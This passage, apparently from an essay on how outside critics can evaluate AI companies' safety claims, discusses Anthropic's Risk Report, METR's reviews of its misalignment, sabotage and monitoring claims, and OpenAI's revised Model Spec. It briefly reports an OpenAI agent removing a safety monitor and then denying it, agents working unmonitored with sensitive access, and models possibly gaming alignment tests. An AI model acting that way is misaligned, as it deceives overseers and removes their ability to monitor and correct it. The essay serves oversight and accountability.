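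Carlsmith replied that reviewers needn't slow the research down, because they could let it go ahead and step in only when they noticed a problem. He was also happy for critics to assume the more demanding version, in which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe, and said this would hardly change his analysis. When a proposer names the harder version, critics know which version to target.

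None of these objections refutes Carlsmith's essay, because he claims only that people have "a real shot", and he himself lists most of these ways to fail. They count for much more against a company that cites the plan as its reason for going ahead. That company relies on a particular version of the plan, with its own reviewers and deadlines, and should be able to describe that version.

### Claims that only insiders can check

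Sometimes the method exists but outsiders can't see it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on misalignment built around eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Four other claims support it, one of which relies on Anthropic's experience with deliberately adversarial training processes. The numbering lets a critic say exactly which step looks weak, but the critic needs Anthropic's data to find out whether it is.

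The report covers models as of 15 July 2026. The most capable of them was an internal model that the public had never used.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, read the unredacted report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

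So a critic who read only the public version would have been too generous about the monitoring, through no fault of their own. METR agreed because the models had limited capability, which protects people only until a more capable model arrives, so a reader can't extend the verdict on July's models to later ones. Anthropic had already released newer models by the time Jurkovic and colleagues published on 20 October.

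The reviewers also said they had worked only from the internal report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments.

METR had much wider access for a second review. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models had been low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic could redact non-public information here too, but METR could tell readers whether it had, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.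 This at least lets outsiders know how much of the argument they cannot see.

METR has a good way of handling reports that change during a review. In March, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, so readers can tell which version each criticism applies to. It included an appendix on how the two reviews differed and promised another review if the public version changed in a way that affected METR's opinions. METR (2026) did much the same in May for a report on automated research.

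Some claims cover models that don't exist yet. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerns Anthropic's argument that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Anthropic also applied this argument to future models within a stated scope. A critic of such a claim has to examine the limits of the scope as well as the two models, because a new model might fall within it and still be dangerous.

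The version a developer runs also includes accidents. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several that Anthropic disclosed in August, including direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and agents that worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. A critique based only on a general description of Anthropic's methods would have missed these problems.

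*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk about auditing companies' safety claims, because companies don't make standardised claims that outsiders could cleanly confirm or refute. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests. Anthropic's numbered claims are a step towards what Cotra wants, although only a few people can check them. She also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety, so even a correct account of how they train their models may soon be out of date.

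### A rulebook that changes

OpenAI's Model Spec is a long public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions and values and use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The foundational value is faithfulness to what people intend. The other four cover avoiding harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and acting with care.

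Although this looks like a large change, some objections to the old Spec still apply to the new one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The absolute prohibitions are the same, and the chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority, is essentially the same. When explaining the earlier Spec, OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity was the company's goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". A critic who objected to that because they wanted a model to act on its own view of what is good can make the same objection to the new text. In it, OpenAI still warns models against treating a guess about what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

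Some objections do need changing. Users can now override the rule that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, which they couldn't before. In a new section of the Spec, OpenAI also tells models to support oversight, correction and shutdown. OpenAI described some of its cuts as style guidance, but Mowshowitz points out that they included most of the material on loving humanity, which he doesn't consider a matter of style. A critic who read only the announcement could have missed this.

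The Spec is also distinct from the models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, and that the company is testing new ways of training them to hold the values. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The Spec calls for honesty and support for oversight, so the incident is evidence about how well OpenAI can get a model to follow such a text, not an objection to the text itself. However well a rulebook is worded, it can't show whether a model will follow it. Telling a model to accept correction states the aim of corrigibility research without supplying a method. To find out whether the training works, a critic has to test a particular model and record which one and when.
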